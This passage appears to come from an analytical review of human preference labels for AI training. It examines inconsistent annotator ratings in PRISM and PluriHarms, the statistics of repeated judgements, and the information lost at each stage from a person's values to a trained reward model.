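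In 44 of the PRISM cases, the two items were identical. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference and that 14 showed a preference constructed on the spot. They attributed four to measurement faults, such as misreading, and one to a real but unsettled view. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the shares describe only inconsistent ratings and don't show how often people give the same item the same rating.

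The result with the clearest practical consequence is from PluriHarms, where removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with below-average inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. If inconsistency were only random noise around a common view, removing the inconsistent annotators shouldn't shift the average in one direction.

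That is a good argument against treating all annotators as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the inconsistent ones had no values to measure. They may hold a more lenient view and report it less reliably. The rating scale could also explain part of the link between severity and consistency. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent and as severe as possible, so if most ratings are high, severe annotators have less room to vary. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the 18.6% is most informative when compared with the share that random removal would flip. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

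Their examples are also consistent with a stable value that was measured badly. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing, worded as maximising power output. An annotator with a lasting objection to nuclear accidents could have missed the danger in the second request, which would be an ordinary loss in judging, like missing the claim about sachets. A 100-point scale also gives annotators little guidance on how to score a greeting.

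Asking people twice can't show whether they misreport a lasting preference or have no preference on some pairs. Suppose they repeat their choice 68% of the time, as in the memory experiment. They might have a lasting preference on every pair and report it correctly 80% of the time. Or they might have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. The repeat rate would be exactly 68% in both cases. Asking a third time doesn't help. Three answers to a two-way choice either all match or contain exactly one matching pair, so the repeat rate already determines how often all three match.

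| Times each person judges a pair | All answers match if every preference is stable but noisy | All answers match if preferences are firm or absent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% |
| 4 | 41% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 36% |

A test that separates the explanations therefore needs at least four rounds, and preferably more, with long enough gaps that people forget their earlier answers. It should keep the wording and order fixed in some rounds and change them in others. If people give the same answer when the wording and order are fixed but switch when they change, they are constructing their preferences from the context. If their answers vary equally in both conditions but their average choice predicts what they choose later, they have a stable preference that single labels measure noisily. If their earlier choices don't predict their later ones at all, they have no preference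 between the options.

A person who considers two answers equally good will choose between them at random, as will a person with no opinion. Rating each answer separately would help distinguish the two. An indifferent person should give both answers similar scores every time, while someone with no opinion may score the same answer at 10 one day and 100 the next.

The evidence doesn't favour one explanation for all questions. Stable similarity ratings suggest that people can apply lasting standards, though the greeting suggests that some ratings don't reflect any. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The difference matters most to a developer when wording drives the choice, because collecting more labels with the same wording would reproduce its effect.

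### Is human judgement the usual bottleneck?

The table lists the most informative measurement for each stage. Audits have a row of their own because they combine judging and recording.

| Stage | Best measurement | Size of the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to judgement | Evaluators' verdicts against a known truth | From almost nothing on easy video comparisons to 0.89 of 1 bit for experts checking ratings | Researchers choose how hard the errors are to spot, and verdicts include slips in recording |
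| Judgement to label | Reprocessing of UltraFeedback's original ratings | Preferred answer changed in nearly half of examples | One software bug, in ratings by an AI system |
| Value to label | Audits of the HH dataset | 7% of labels rejected by all eight reward models, about 25% in dispute | No independent truth, and close calls count as errors |
| Label to model | Match with held-out labels, corrected by a repeat test | 73% match, or about 83% after correction | The correction rests on 46 repeated choices |

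Cao calls human cognitive capacity the "typical bottleneck" in the path from value to label, which assumes that judging usually has a smaller capacity than recording. Support for the claim comes from experiments in economics and cognitive science showing that people simplify problems to save effort, not from measurements of preference labels.

For hard factual checks, the measurements support Cao. A two-button form can pass 0.71 bits even if people slip 5% of the time. The experts' verdicts on the teaching-video ratings carried only about 0.11 bits, and people who answered difficult questions with an AI model's help added roughly 0.03 bits of information about whether the model was right. Improving the form would therefore do little for either group.

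The assumption fails when judging is easy or the target is more detailed. For some types of fault, people chose the better video every time, so recording mistakes would be the only source of error there. If the target is how much better one answer is, a choice between two buttons can record at most 1 bit, while a judgement that correlates at 0.95 with the target holds 1.68 bits of information about it. The studies above don't measure this correlation for preference data, so it is unknown whether annotators usually judge that well. The fault in UltraFeedback was unrelated to human cognitive limits.

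None of these studies measures all three stages on the same items. The rows of the table come from different tasks and people, so the losses can't be ranked by size, and Cao's claim about the typical case remains an assumption.
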